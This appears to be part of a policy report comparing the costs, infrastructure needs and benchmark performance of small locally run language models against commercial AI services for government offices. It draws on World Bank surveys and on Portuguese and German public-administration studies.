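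The office could buy a server like the one Khalil and colleagues tested:

- **Hardware:** Knoop and Holtmann put the RTX 5090 at $2,000 in January 2026. With another $2,000 for the rest of the server and a life of four years, hardware costs $1,000 a year.
- **Electricity:** At 192 tokens per second, with some time to read prompts, the server is busy for about 1.6 hours per working day. If it draws 500 watts when busy and 70 watts when idle, it uses 200 kWh a year to answer requests and 585 kWh to wait for them. At $0.20 per kWh, the total is $157.
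- **Staff time:** Two hours a week for updates, user accounts and repairs, at $30 an hour, comes to about $3,000 a year.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) rented a server from Microsoft's cloud service for $6.98 an hour per H100 chip. At that rate, using one chip for ten hours each working day would cost $17,450 a year. Reserved or interruptible capacity costs 30 to 70 per cent as much.

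OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens in January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large one, cost $15 per million output tokens in June. Input tokens typically cost about a fifth as much, or $3. Both companies have released newer models since, so these prices are only a guide.

| Arrangement | Hardware, rental or tokens | Electricity | Extra staff time | Total per year |
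|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own server | $1,000 | $157 | $3,000 | about $4,160 |
| Rented H100, office hours | $17,450 | included | $3,000 | about $20,450 |
| Small commercial model | $138 | included | none | $138 |
| Large commercial model | $6,000 | included | none | $6,000 |

Electricity makes up less than 4 per cent of the cost of owning the server, and would still be under a tenth if power cost twice as much. Yang and Armour found a similar imbalance for more powerful equipment, which cost $24,000 to $34,000 and used $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year.

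Staff time is the least certain figure. A technician who earns $5 an hour would cost the office only $500 a year, but many small institutions have no technician and would have to pay a contractor. Commercial services also take some staff time to manage, and the table includes only the additional hours needed to run a model locally.

A more expensive machine would change the result. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* lists a version with 256 GB of memory at $12,299 in September 2026, or about $3,075 a year over four years. With staff time included, the desktop would cost slightly more than the large commercial model.

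### When owning becomes cheaper

Owning a server costs about $4,120 a year before it answers a single request, including $120 of electricity for idling. Each request then adds about $0.00007 of electricity. The break-even volume is:

requests per year = fixed cost of owning ÷ (service's price per request − electricity per request)

Running a model locally becomes cheaper than renting the large commercial model, at $0.012 a request, above about 346,000 requests a year. For the small commercial model, at $0.000275 a request, the threshold is about 20 million requests a year.

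| Requests per working day at which owning becomes cheaper | Small commercial model | Large commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting staff time | 80,000 | 1,400 |
| Leaving staff time out | 22,000 | 380 |

With 2,000 requests a day, the office would save about $1,800 a year by replacing the large commercial model with its own server, but the server would run a smaller model. The small commercial model is a fairer comparison, because Knoop and Holtmann consider the cheapest commercial models comparable to open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. To break even against it, the office would need 80,000 requests a day, 40 times as many. At that volume, a server generating 192 tokens per second would take 58 hours to write one day's answers, so the office would also need software that batches requests well.

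Published studies often give more favourable estimates for owning, mainly because they assume heavier use and leave out staff. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated that a server with one RTX 5090 pays for itself within three months. Running Qwen3-30B on it instead of paying for OpenAI's GPT-5 recovered the cost in 2.5 months. They assumed that the card runs at full capacity throughout the working day, producing 114 million tokens a month. They counted no staff time and no hardware besides the card, yet they recommended such models to small businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the same calculation gives a payback time of more than two years.

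Knoop and Holtmann show how much the payback time depends on volume. An RTX 5090 repays its price in 292 days compared with GPT-5 nano if it handles 30 million tokens a day, which they call moderate use. That volume equals 15,000 requests a day of the size in the example above. At 1 million tokens a day, repayment takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, by which time the card would be worthless.

Rented hardware also costs less per token the more heavily it is used. Patil found that output from an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B cost $7.60 per million tokens at one request per second, $0.79 at ten, and $0.31 at full capacity. The office in the example averages one request every 14.4 seconds, far below the lowest rate in the test. It would pay about $70 per million output tokens for a rented chip, nearly five times the price of the large commercial model.

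Very large users can save a great deal by running their own models. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant with heavy traffic would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial service at list price, and about $200,000 on its operator's own hardware. The second figure leaves out engineers' pay, which is unlikely to close the 30-fold gap. A national tax or benefits service might have that much traffic.

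Sharing the hardware can matter more than owning it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared the cost of one developer's programming work on different systems. The work cost $8,785 with Anthropic's Claude, $10,752 on a server reserved for that developer, and $2,560 on a server shared with others. Claude was the cheapest of the three per token, because the provider charges much less for text it has recently processed. Claude's total was higher than the shared server's because it processed 17 times as many tokens.

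### Offline use, data control and predictable bills

If electricity is a small cost and commercial tokens are cheap, the case for a local model has to rest mainly on other benefits.

The clearest advantage of running a model locally is offline use. A health worker with a model on a phone or laptop can use it in a village with no signal, where a remote service would not work. A server in the building can keep working when the internet fails, as long as the local network is up, but travelling staff can't reach it offline. If the server's only graphics card breaks, everyone loses the service until a replacement arrives.

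Data control is a strong reason for bodies that hold medical, tax or child-protection records to run a model locally, especially if the law forbids them to send the data abroad. But keeping records in the building does not make them secure. A small office may be worse than a large provider at updating software and controlling access, and laptops can be stolen. A server rented from a data centre in the same country may meet the legal requirement with less risk.

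Predictable cost matters to institutions with fixed annual budgets. Token bills rise with use, and reasoning modes can raise them sharply. If the answers in the example grew from 500 to 5,000 tokens, the yearly bill would rise from $138 to about $1,040 for the small commercial model and from $6,000 to $39,750 for the large one. The office's own server would cost only slightly more to run, but people would wait much longer for answers. Offices can also set a spending limit with a commercial provider, so predictable cost is a weaker reason than the other two. It matters more where the institution must pay in a foreign currency whose exchange rate may jump.

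### Weak grids and solar power

For a clinic with a small solar system, peak power and energy use over the whole day matter more than watt-hours per answer.

Consider a dense 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, which takes about 16 GB. The limits below come from the memory speeds and power ratings that Adolf lists:

| Hardware | Rated power | Highest possible speed | Time for 500 tokens | Energy for 500 tokens |
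|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 120 W | 16 tokens per second | 31 seconds | 1.0 Wh |
| RTX 5090 card | 575 W | 112 tokens per second | 4.5 seconds | 0.7 Wh |

The graphics card uses less energy per answer, but a server with this card could overload the 300-watt solar system in the earlier example, while the slower AMD machine would run without trouble. (It is possible to lower the card's power limit, which makes it slower.)

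Idle power matters even more over a full day. A server that idles at 70 watts uses 1.7 kWh in 24 hours without processing any requests, which is a lot for the batteries of a small solar installation. A desktop that idles below 10 watts uses less than 0.24 kWh.

A laptop that draws 50 watts and has a 70 Wh battery can keep running a model for 84 minutes after the power fails. At 20 tokens per second, that is enough for about 200 answers of 500 tokens each. Phones draw much less power, but they can hold only small models and slow down when they get hot.

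A remote service needs the least local power, because the clinic powers only a phone and perhaps a router, while the data centre powers the model. A clinic that runs on solar power therefore has a reason to use a remote model if its mobile signal is more reliable than its power supply. A local model makes more sense where the signal is less reliable than the power.

### The case for cheap shared access

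The $4,160 that one office spends on its own server would pay for 30 offices of the same size to use the small commercial model, at $138 per office, or about 69 cents per employee per year. None of them would have to choose hardware, install software or wait for a spare part, and when the provider releases a better model, they could switch to it without buying anything. Public bodies that want as many people as possible to use AI should take this comparison seriously.

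An office could also afford the large commercial model for some tasks, since the same $4,160 would pay for about 347,000 requests to it. The office could use the small commercial model for most of its work and the large one for difficult letters, and still spend less than it would on a server running a single small model. Ask Viamo Anything, the telephone service described earlier, extends the same approach to people who have only a basic phone.

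A provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or stop serving a country, and an office that has built its procedures around one service may find it hard to leave. Open-weight models reduce this risk even for institutions that never run one themselves, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price.

Institutions can also pool their requests on a server they control. In Patil's test, one H100 generated about 2,450 tokens per second when ten requests arrived each second. An office of 200 averages 35 tokens per second, so about 70 such offices could share the chip, with room to spare for busy hours. Each would pay about $250 a year for the rental, plus a share of one technical team. A health ministry or an association of municipalities could run such a service in its own country. The service would cost less and use less energy per answer than 70 separate servers,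 but it would still need a reliable connection to every office.

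## What limits AI use in under-resourced public institutions

At the prices above, a small commercial model would cost an office of 200 people about $138 a year, so its price can't be the main reason many public institutions make little use of AI. They also face unreliable power and internet, records that exist only on paper, untrained staff and a shortage of people who can check whether a system works. Small models help with some of these problems but make others worse.

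### The compute divide

The compute divide is the unequal distribution of AI computing capacity between and within countries. High-income countries hold 77 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank, although only about a sixth of the world's people live there.

Another common figure is that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. The United Nations Development Programme published it in 2024, using data from Zindi, an online network of African data scientists. Many people in such a network build and train models, which takes far more compute than running them. The figure is therefore evidence about research and development, and doesn't show that clinics lack the hardware to run a finished model. A clinic with a good internet connection can also use a data centre in another country.

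Most public institutions will never train a model, and they are more likely to run into basic shortages. The World Bank compares countries on several of them:

| Measure | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to electricity (2023) | nearly all | under half |
| People who use the internet (2024) | 93% | 27% |
| Internet speed | over 300 megabits per second | under 25 megabits per second |
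| Price of a basic fixed broadband subscription | about 1% of monthly income | 29% of monthly income |
| Adults who own a mobile phone (2024) | 95% | 63% |
| Price of a typical smartphone | about 4% of monthly income | about 60% of monthly income |

In lower-middle-income countries, 54 per cent of people use the internet. Institutions connected to the grid can still lose power. About three quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report outages, as do half of those in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

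Smartphone ownership in Africa was 24 per cent in 2024, compared with 56 per cent worldwide, according to figures from the mobile industry association GSMA cited by ICTworks, a blog about technology in international development. The median entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39, which was 64 per cent of a month's income for the poorest 40 per cent of Africans.

Most of these figures describe populations, and institutions can be better equipped than the people they serve. A ministry in the capital may have fast broadband while most residents are offline. The figures matter most for services that residents are meant to use on their own phones.

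### What governments report

The best evidence about governments comes from a World Bank survey for its *World Development Report 2026*. The Bank contacted authorities in 129 economies, and 57 national digital agencies or equivalent ministries answered the main questionnaire: 12 in low-income economies, 12 in lower-middle-income, 16 in upper-middle-income and 17 in high-income. Those that answered may be better organised than those that did not. The respondents also work on national digital policy, so they know about a village clinic's problems mostly at second hand.

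The Bank asked separately about AI for internal work and AI in services that the public uses. For internal work, the most common barrier was the quality and availability of data. Low- and middle-income countries most often reported shortages of data, money and skilled people.

The main barriers to AI use in public-facing services were connectivity, language, and a lack of skills among both front-line workers and the residents they serve. More than three quarters of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies reported AI's limited ability in local languages as an important barrier.

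Among governments in the low- and lower-middle-income economies, 80 per cent had either no way to evaluate AI performance or only basic monitoring, such as usage statistics. Only 17 per cent had formal guidelines on how civil servants should use generative AI. None of the governments in the 12 low-income economies had an enterprise licence, which gives staff official accounts with privacy protections.

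The survey can't show how important computing power is compared with these problems, because the eleven possible barriers to internal use that the Bank offered respondents included computing hardware only as part of tight budgets or outdated IT systems. The answers do show that governments have serious problems that would remain even if hardware were free.

### Poorly funded institutions in rich countries

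The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes the spread of AI in government as uneven. It reports that 35 of 36 OECD countries use AI in at least one area of government, but a country would count if its tax authority used AI, even if none of its small councils did.

Staff often start using AI before their employers have a plan for it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) presents a Google-sponsored survey in which public servants were sceptical about how well governments are deploying AI overall, even though their own use was rising.

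Surveys of schools and courts point to a shortage of training and guidance:

- **Schools:** In an OECD survey that the World Bank cites, 39 per cent of teachers in 34 high-income countries had used AI in their teaching in the previous year. About 64 per cent reported a moderate or high need for training in it, and 40 per cent had received some. In the five lower-middle-income countries, more teachers had used AI (51 per cent) and slightly more had received training (43 per cent).
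- **Courts:** UNESCO surveyed 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, rich and poor. It found that 44 per cent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent had received guidance on how to do so.

Staff who have no approved tool, or dislike the one they have, tend to use a free chatbot. In a study of 32,000 employees in 47 countries, across all kinds of employer, nearly 70 per cent preferred free public tools to their employer's, and almost half had uploaded sensitive organisational data to public platforms. A local model could keep such data on site, but if it is slow or noticeably worse than the free chatbot, many staff will probably continue to paste case files into the chatbot.

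Maintaining a server also costs more per employee at small councils and hospitals. In the earlier example, maintenance took two hours a week and cost about $3,000 a year, or $15 for each of 200 employees. A council with 20 employees would need about the same amount of maintenance, which would cost $150 per employee. Even in a rich country, it is also less likely to have anyone who can do the work.

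### Which obstacles a small model removes

The table shows the likely effect of running a small model on the institution's own device instead of using a remote service.

| Obstacle | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No data-centre hardware | removes it | an ordinary computer can run the finished model |
| Unreliable internet | removes it for staff | residents may still need a connection to reach the service |
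| Laws against sending records abroad | usually removes it | the records stay in the building |
| Difficulty paying foreign suppliers | eases it | there is no bill for tokens, but the hardware is often imported |
| Unreliable electricity | eases or worsens it | a laptop has a battery, while a server needs constant power |
| Poor support for local languages | eases or worsens it | someone can fine-tune the model, but small models often start out weaker |
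| Paper records and incompatible databases | leaves it | no model can use data it can't read |
| Untrained staff | leaves it | they still need to recognise wrong answers |
| Residents without smartphones | leaves or worsens it | basic phones can't run a language model |
| No technical staff | worsens it | the institution takes over work that a provider would do |
| No capacity to test AI | eases or worsens it | a single-task model is easier to test than a general one |

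A small local model directly helps with privacy and budgets at most, two of the eleven barriers in the World Bank's question about internal use. It can even make budget problems worse, since a server often costs more than a cheap commercial service.

Only 40 per cent of Africa's mobile internet subscribers go online with a 4G or 5G smartphone, according to ICTworks, which acknowledges that the other handsets can't run a useful model. This weakens its argument that African governments should rely on small models that run on the phones people already carry. The plan could work for health workers whose employer provides a suitable phone, but a voice or text service that uses a remote model would reach far more residents.

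Poor data is an obstacle whatever the size of the model. Two thirds of experts surveyed in Latin America and the Caribbean said their governments' information systems were only partly digitised. AI can help. In one study cited by the World Bank, digitising large tables with AI cost one fiftieth as much as traditional outsourcing and cut the share of tables with structural errors from 61.4 to 0.35 per cent. If the records aren't confidential, an office could rent a large model for this one-off job and use a small one for everyday work.

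### Maintaining, securing and testing a local model

The World Bank recommends that, before a government deploys any AI system, it should have people who can turn users' needs into technical requirements, judge the system's output, and understand how the model, data and interface fit together. Adapting a model to the institution's own records also takes data engineers. A small council might find one person who can do some of this, but the system would then depend on that person staying.

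Security is a particular weakness. High-income countries have more than 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while only six low-income countries have a team in the main international forum for such teams. The World Bank warns that local hosting can be less secure than a well-managed foreign cloud service if a government can't maintain its systems or detect intruders. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine lifted its ban on storing government data in the cloud and moved more than 100 state registries to foreign providers. The registries kept working while the war destroyed buildings and equipment in Ukraine.

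AI has also made it riskier to run a server without regular updates. Finding an unknown software flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take days, but AI can cut this to minutes. An office that installs security updates every few months is therefore at greater risk than a few years ago. Running a model on a laptop that never connects to a network is much less risky.

Commercial and downloaded models are more evenly matched on testing. A commercial provider may change a model without much notice, and an office then has to check that the new version still handles its letters correctly. A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it, so test results remain valid until the office's forms, rules or cases change. But someone still has to run the initial tests, and most governments in the poorer half of the World Bank's survey had little capacity for that. A national health agency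 could test one model on local cases and share the results with every clinic that uses it, which would be much more realistic than asking each clinic to run its own tests.

### Dependence on suppliers

The World Bank describes how a government can become tied to one supplier before it signs a contract. A supplier offers a free pilot, the agency connects its databases, and the system accumulates settings, corrections and records of past decisions. The agency would lose that work if it switched to a competitor, so the first supplier can charge more.

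Open-weight models make it easier to switch providers, because several companies can host the same model. A government can also keep using a model after its developer raises prices, closes down or leaves the country. Experts can examine the model and adapt it to a local language. Competition from open models pushes down the price of closed ones, which benefits even institutions that never download a model.

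Even with an open model, an institution depends on others. If a contractor builds the application around the model and keeps the settings and records, the institution depends on that contractor. The hardware comes from a handful of chip makers. The institution also relies on outside developers to train a new model when the current one becomes outdated. An outdated model hardly matters for sorting letters, but it could be a serious problem for fraud detection or cyberdefence, where criminals have access to the newest models.

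The companies that train the most capable open models can stop releasing them. This could affect Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America built on Meta's Llama 3. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated nearly 200 professionals and more than 60 institutions from 15 countries to develop it. Meta has since paused work on its most powerful open model and released a newer model, Muse Spark, as a closed product. Latam-GPT still works, but its developers may have to build the next version on another company's model.

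The World Bank calls this a closing window, citing data from Stanford's AI Index. The share of newly released "notable" models with downloadable parameters fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2025. (A model counts as notable if, for example, it was the best of its kind at release or has a million monthly users.) The Bank describes the decline as steady, but its own yearly figures are more uneven:

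| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notable models that are open | 46% | 56% | 53% | 45% | 50% | 39% | 40% |

The share of notable models that are open can fall without the number of open models falling, because the total also changes. The figures also do not separate out models that fit on one computer, which are the ones a small institution could run. Those models improved rapidly over the same period, and the best open models of any size were only about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. The figures are a reason to avoid depending on one developer's future releases, but they are weak evidence that public institutions will run out of usable models.

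### Small AI or national models

Governments disagree about how much of this technology a country should own. The World Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and leave building frontier models to others for now. It favours small AI, a term it uses broadly, and stresses interoperability, the use of common standards that let a government combine several suppliers' products or replace one.

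The Bank worries that national models and large data centres attract politicians because they are visible, while cleaning up data and training staff are not. It points to Singapore's SEA-LION project, which develops language models for Southeast Asia. The team first planned to train models from scratch, then switched to adapting open models when better ones became available.

ICTworks makes a similar case by calculating that Canada's $2 billion programme for national AI computing would pay for 50 million smartphones at $40 each. The programme's budget is in Canadian dollars, so the number is closer to 36 million. More importantly, a $40 phone is unlikely to run a useful language model, so the comparison supports connecting people to remote services more than it supports the small on-device models that ICTworks recommends.

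Supporters of national capacity can point out that a few countries control the most advanced chips, the largest cloud services and the leading models, and that any of them could restrict access during a dispute. The World Bank acknowledges this danger but thinks domestic problems such as poor connectivity and missing data may hold many countries back more. That seems right for most uses today. But a country that plans to run its tax or benefits system on foreign AI has more reason to worry about losing access, because even a brief interruption could do great harm.

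Language is another argument for national investment, because companies have little commercial reason to serve small or poor language communities. India's government gave Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched models with 30 and 105 billion parameters, trained entirely in India. That is about 17.5 million chip-hours, 35 times what the first Apertus 8B needed, and would cost roughly $37 million to $86 million at the reserved cloud prices described earlier. Even $37 million would pay for a year of the small commercial model for more than 260,000 offices of 200 people. The investment may well be worthwhile for India, where hundreds of millions of people could benefit from better models in their own languages, but it would be much harder to justify in a country of five million.

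Governments can also gain a good deal of control without training a model. They can host open-weight models on public servers, or negotiate a bulk price for cloud computing that universities, start-ups and public agencies share. A small country can keep its servers abroad under its own law, as Estonia does with its "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds backups of critical government data. A public data centre is riskier because, the World Bank warns, it may be underused if the country lacks affordable energy and people with the skills to use it.

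For most poor countries, local-language data is probably a better first investment than a national model. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research and education network signed 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies, which increased the available high-quality Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The preliminary cost estimate is less than $10 an hour, or under $100,000 for 10,000 hours. Researchers can use the recordings to improve whichever open model is best at the time.

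## Small models in government offices

Much of the work in a government office is reading and writing. Staff answer residents' questions, look up rules, summarise reports, draft letters, send cases to the right department and translate. Two studies from 2026, one in Portugal and one in Germany, tested language models on parts of this work. In both, open models that a government can run itself did about as well as commercial ones. But the successful model in Portugal was not small, and in Germany the results depended heavily on the choice of small model.

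### A public-service chatbot in Portugal

The Portuguese government's website, gov.pt, describes more than 2,300 public services, from passport applications to registering a newborn. Since January 2025 it has had a chatbot, run by a large technology company, that answers from the site's own pages. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, describe a competitor that they built at the University of Lisbon, in partnership with the state agency responsible for the site. Their chatbot runs on local hardware and uses about 2,300 pages copied from the site. It handles a question in four steps:

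1. Software finds up to ten page or section titles that seem relevant.
2. The language model decides whether the question fits any of those titles. If it doesn't, the chatbot says the question is outside its field and suggests rewording it.
3. If it does, the software searches the paragraphs of every page, giving equal weight to shared words and similar meaning, and picks up to three pages.
4. The model reads those pages with the question and writes an answer.

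The team's best model was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that the same group had trained further on Portuguese. At 4 bits per parameter, it fits in about 48 GB of graphics memory. The paper calls it small, which is fair compared with the largest commercial models, but it has more than twice the 30 billion parameters an ordinary computer can usually handle.

To test the systems, the team picked 125 snippets of text from the site and wrote a question that each one answers. They added 12 questions on unrelated subjects, such as a recipe for codfish, and 9 that sound like public services but have no answer on the site, such as how to claim a refund for a Tarot reading. Then they produced a wordier version of each of the 146 questions, with some personal background, for a total of 292. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from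 0 to 5.

| System | Direct questions | Uses retrieval | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 4.14 | yes | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | yes | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B | 3.53 | no | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.29 | no | 3.45 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.31 | no | 3.10 |
| Mistral 24B | 3.25 | no | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B | 2.84 | yes | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B | 2.56 | no | 2.48 |

The local and commercial systems tied, averaging 4.06 and 4.02 over both sets. The judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, because the team built Gervásio 70B on the same model. This is probably not a serious problem. Dalerci and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and two other judges for the German benchmark and found no significant tendency for the judges to score their own output higher.

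The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse. Even with retrieval, it scored more than a point below the commercial chatbot and lower than the 70-billion-parameter model did without retrieval. Retrieval added 0.2 to 0.3 points to the small model's score and 0.4 to 0.6 to the large one's.

Some of the gain attributed to retrieval may come from the check in step 2. The right response to 42 of the 292 questions is to say that they are out of scope. A chatbot without that check may answer them anyway, which could lower its average score by up to 0.7 points.

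The team did not test the two mid-sized models with retrieval, although they matter most to an institution with a single good graphics card. Mistral 24B would score between 3.5 and 3.9 if retrieval helped it as much as it helped the Gervásio models. That might be good enough for a town council, but someone would have to test it.

The local system scored 0 on 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered, each time because it wrongly classified the question as out of scope. These failures were fairly safe, since a refusal does less harm than a wrong deadline or fee would. The average scores don't show how many of its other answers contained such errors. The system also declined 98 per cent of a separate set of 61 improper or risky questions, such as requests for a medical diagnosis, while the commercial chatbot declined them all.

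### Speed and cost of the Portuguese system

The team ran the load tests on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 data-centre cards and measured how long users waited for 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The figures below are for two copies of each model, with five cards per copy.

| Model | 100 users at once, median | 100 users, slowest 5% | 500 users at once, median | 500 users, slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
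| 70 billion parameters | 23 seconds | 30 seconds or more | 60 seconds | 89 seconds or more |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 second | 1.5 seconds or more | 9.4 seconds | 15 seconds or more |

A 300-token answer takes more than a minute at the first of these speeds. Few residents would wait that long, although a national website may seldom have 100 people asking at once. The model was served with llama.cpp, which also handled simultaneous users poorly in Khalil and colleagues' tests of an office server. Software that handles them better might shorten the wait considerably.

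The paper gives no price for either system, saying only that the costs are "comfortably within reach" of the agencies responsible. A rough calculation supports this for a national agency. If each card costs $8,000 and lasts four years, ten cards cost $20,000 a year. At their rated 300 watts each, they use at most 26,000 kWh a year, which costs about $5,300 at $0.20 per kWh. For the same $25,300, the agency could send about 2.1 million requests a year to the large commercial model in the earlier office example. A busy national service could well receive more than that, but a single municipality would not. The estimate leaves out the rest of the machine and the staff, who would probably cost more than the cards.

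The study shows that a government can use a model it controls to match one company's chatbot on one well-organised website. Portuguese has plenty of text online, and the Lisbon group had already built a Portuguese language model and a Portuguese search model. The researchers wrote the questions from the answers, so each proper question had a clear answer on the site. Real residents ask about their own cases, leave out important details and sometimes want something that no page covers. The researchers expect their lessons to apply to other countries and languages. The system design probably will, but the scores could be much lower where the rules exist only on paper or the language has little text online.

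### Germany's benchmark for public administration

Germany's public services employed about 5.4 million people in 2024, and more than a million of them are due to retire by 2030. Dalerci and colleagues, who work at the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei, say authorities often choose a language model because of press coverage or its country of origin. Their benchmark, MÖVE, is meant to give authorities a better basis for choosing. Bundesdruckerei's *Find the right language model with MÖVE* states that the company pays for the project from its own research budget.

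The team tested 39 models on three kinds of work, all in German:

- **Summarising:** EU laws, Swiss court decisions, ministry publications and 40 documents that experts had summarised by hand.
- **Answering questions from a text:** Wikipedia articles, administrative documents and the full text of three German laws. The model received the text directly, so this did not test retrieval.
- **Extracting topics:** short lists of keywords for administrative documents.

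Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine several measures, such as how closely a summary matches the reference in meaning, whether another AI model rates its claims as correct, and whether it is in German. In this benchmark, small models have up to about 20 billion parameters, medium models have up to 70 billion, and large models have more. The last row of the table shows the share of claims in an answer that the supplied text supports.

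| Task | Large, average | Medium, average | Small, average | Best small open model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.646 | Phi-4, 0.770 | Mistral Large 3, 0.780 |
| Answering questions | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.606 | Gemma 2 9B, 0.693 | Mistral Large 2.1, 0.704 |
| Extracting topics | 0.610 | 0.598 | 0.494 | Gemma 2 9B, 0.671 | Gemma 2 9B, 0.671 |
| Keeping to the text | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.61 | Phi-4, 0.81 | Mixtral 8x22B, 0.83 |

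The small models did clearly worse on average, but an office needs only one model, and the best small ones matched or nearly matched the large ones. Their averages are low partly because 10 of the 22 small models have fewer than 5 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4 has about 15 billion and Google's Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion, so either would run on a good laptop when quantized to 4 bits.

OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini tied with Phi-4 on summaries and had the highest average over the three tasks. The benchmark counts it as small, but OpenAI has never disclosed its size or released it for download, so its score is weak evidence for small local models. Gemma 2 9B came fifth on the same average, 0.003 points behind GPT-4o Mini, which is well within the margin of error.

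The exact rankings mean little, because 16 models were statistically tied for first place in question answering and different AI judges disagreed about the same answers. The benchmark's judge marked claims as unsupported unless the text stated them explicitly, so Phi-4's score of 0.81 doesn't mean that one claim in five was false.

The team chose the models in April 2026, and the newest was released in December 2025. Gemma 2 9B came out in July 2024 and Phi-4 in December 2024. Small models have improved a good deal since then, so the benchmark probably understates what an office can now run on the same laptop.

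### Good enough for which tasks?

The German results suggest that a well-chosen model with 9 to 15 billion parameters is good enough to summarize ordinary reports and answer questions about a short passage, provided that someone can check the output against the source. The 8-billion-parameter model in Portugal did poorly, probably partly because the system had to find the right text and then work from up to three whole pages, some of them irrelevant, whereas the German tests gave the model the right text. The choice of model probably mattered too, since Gervásio 8B comes from the same family as Llama 3.1 8B, which did not reach the top ten in question answering in Germany.

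Small models find long legal texts harder than short administrative passages. Qwen3 4B ranked first of 39 models on questions about administrative documents, with passages averaging about 400 words. On the full text of laws, which averaged more than 5,500 words, it fell to 20th, and its score for factual correctness dropped from 0.557 to 0.291. An office that uses a small model to search its rules should therefore give it the relevant paragraphs rather than the whole law.

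Small models also did badly when they had to rely on memory. In a separate test, the models had to identify whether each of 64 German parties had agreed with, disagreed with or stayed neutral on political proposals. GPT-4o Mini was the only small model to reach the top ten. The median accuracy of the small European models was 31 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three answers.

Sorting letters by department is close to topic extraction, the task at which small models did best. It should be easier, because a mail room has a fixed list of departments, whereas the test allowed any keyword. The main failure in the test was in format, with the weakest models producing lists 20 to 60 times as long as they should have been. Software that accepts only names from the department list would catch this.

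Some very small models did not reliably write in German. Only 42 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's summaries were in German, and only 46 per cent were for EuroLLM 1.7B, a model designed for European languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was at least 99 per cent.

The benchmark did not cover drafting or translation. The best evidence on drafting is still Saad-Falcon and colleagues' finding that the best local model handled 89 per cent of everyday chat prompts about as well as a much larger one. Drafting is also a fairly safe use because an official normally reads the draft before it goes out, although a tired official may miss an invented paragraph number. The small specialised translation models in the UNESCO report did well on familiar kinds of text. An office should have a speaker of the language check any translation with legal effect, whatever the size of the model.

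Choosing a small model can save a great deal of energy on this work. Dalerci and colleagues estimate that Mistral Large 3 used 27 times as much energy per summary as GPT-4o Mini and scored only 0.01 higher. They calculated these figures from each model's size and output length, so the GPT-4o Mini figure relies on a guess about that model's size. The estimates also exclude the energy needed to read the document. When the team measured some runs directly, extracting a few keywords from long documents used up to nine times as much energy as estimated.

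### What governments actually run

Government offices that run their own AI system often use models too large for an ordinary computer. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026), a study for the body that coordinates IT between Germany's federal and state governments, describes seven systems as they stood in October 2025. The table shows five of them and a newer one from Austria.

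| System | Users | Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ | German federal agencies | a choice of about 50 local models | federal IT centre |
| AIGude | Hesse's state administration (pilot) | Mixtral 8x7B, 47 billion parameters | state IT provider, on five graphics processors |
| NRW.Genius | North Rhine-Westphalia's state administration | several | locally for sensitive data, otherwise also in the cloud |
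| LLMoin | Hamburg and several other states and municipalities | OpenAI's GPT models | Microsoft's cloud |
| MUCGPT | Munich | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Microsoft's cloud |
| GovGPT | Austria's public administration | European models | federal computing centre |

All six offer much the same functions, mainly chat, summarising, drafting and answering questions about documents. Tiemann and Wachsmann compared the German systems' licences, architecture and data protection, but did not measure the quality of the answers or the time saved.

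KIPITZ is the largest attempt to keep this work on the government's own machines. According to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, it uses open models to keep sensitive data off the servers of American technology companies, and the federal administration's open models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek. One copy of the system is cleared for restricted documents, the lowest level of official secrecy. An agency that wants to join works out with the IT centre how many graphics processors it needs, then pays for them. Heise online reports a 2026 budget of 1.7 million euros and estimated hardware costs of 40 million euros. A central government can justify that expense for security reasons, but the system costs far more than running a cheap model on an office computer.

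An office that runs a model locally risks using an outdated one. In October 2025, Hesse's pilot was still using a model from December 2023, although small models improve every few months.

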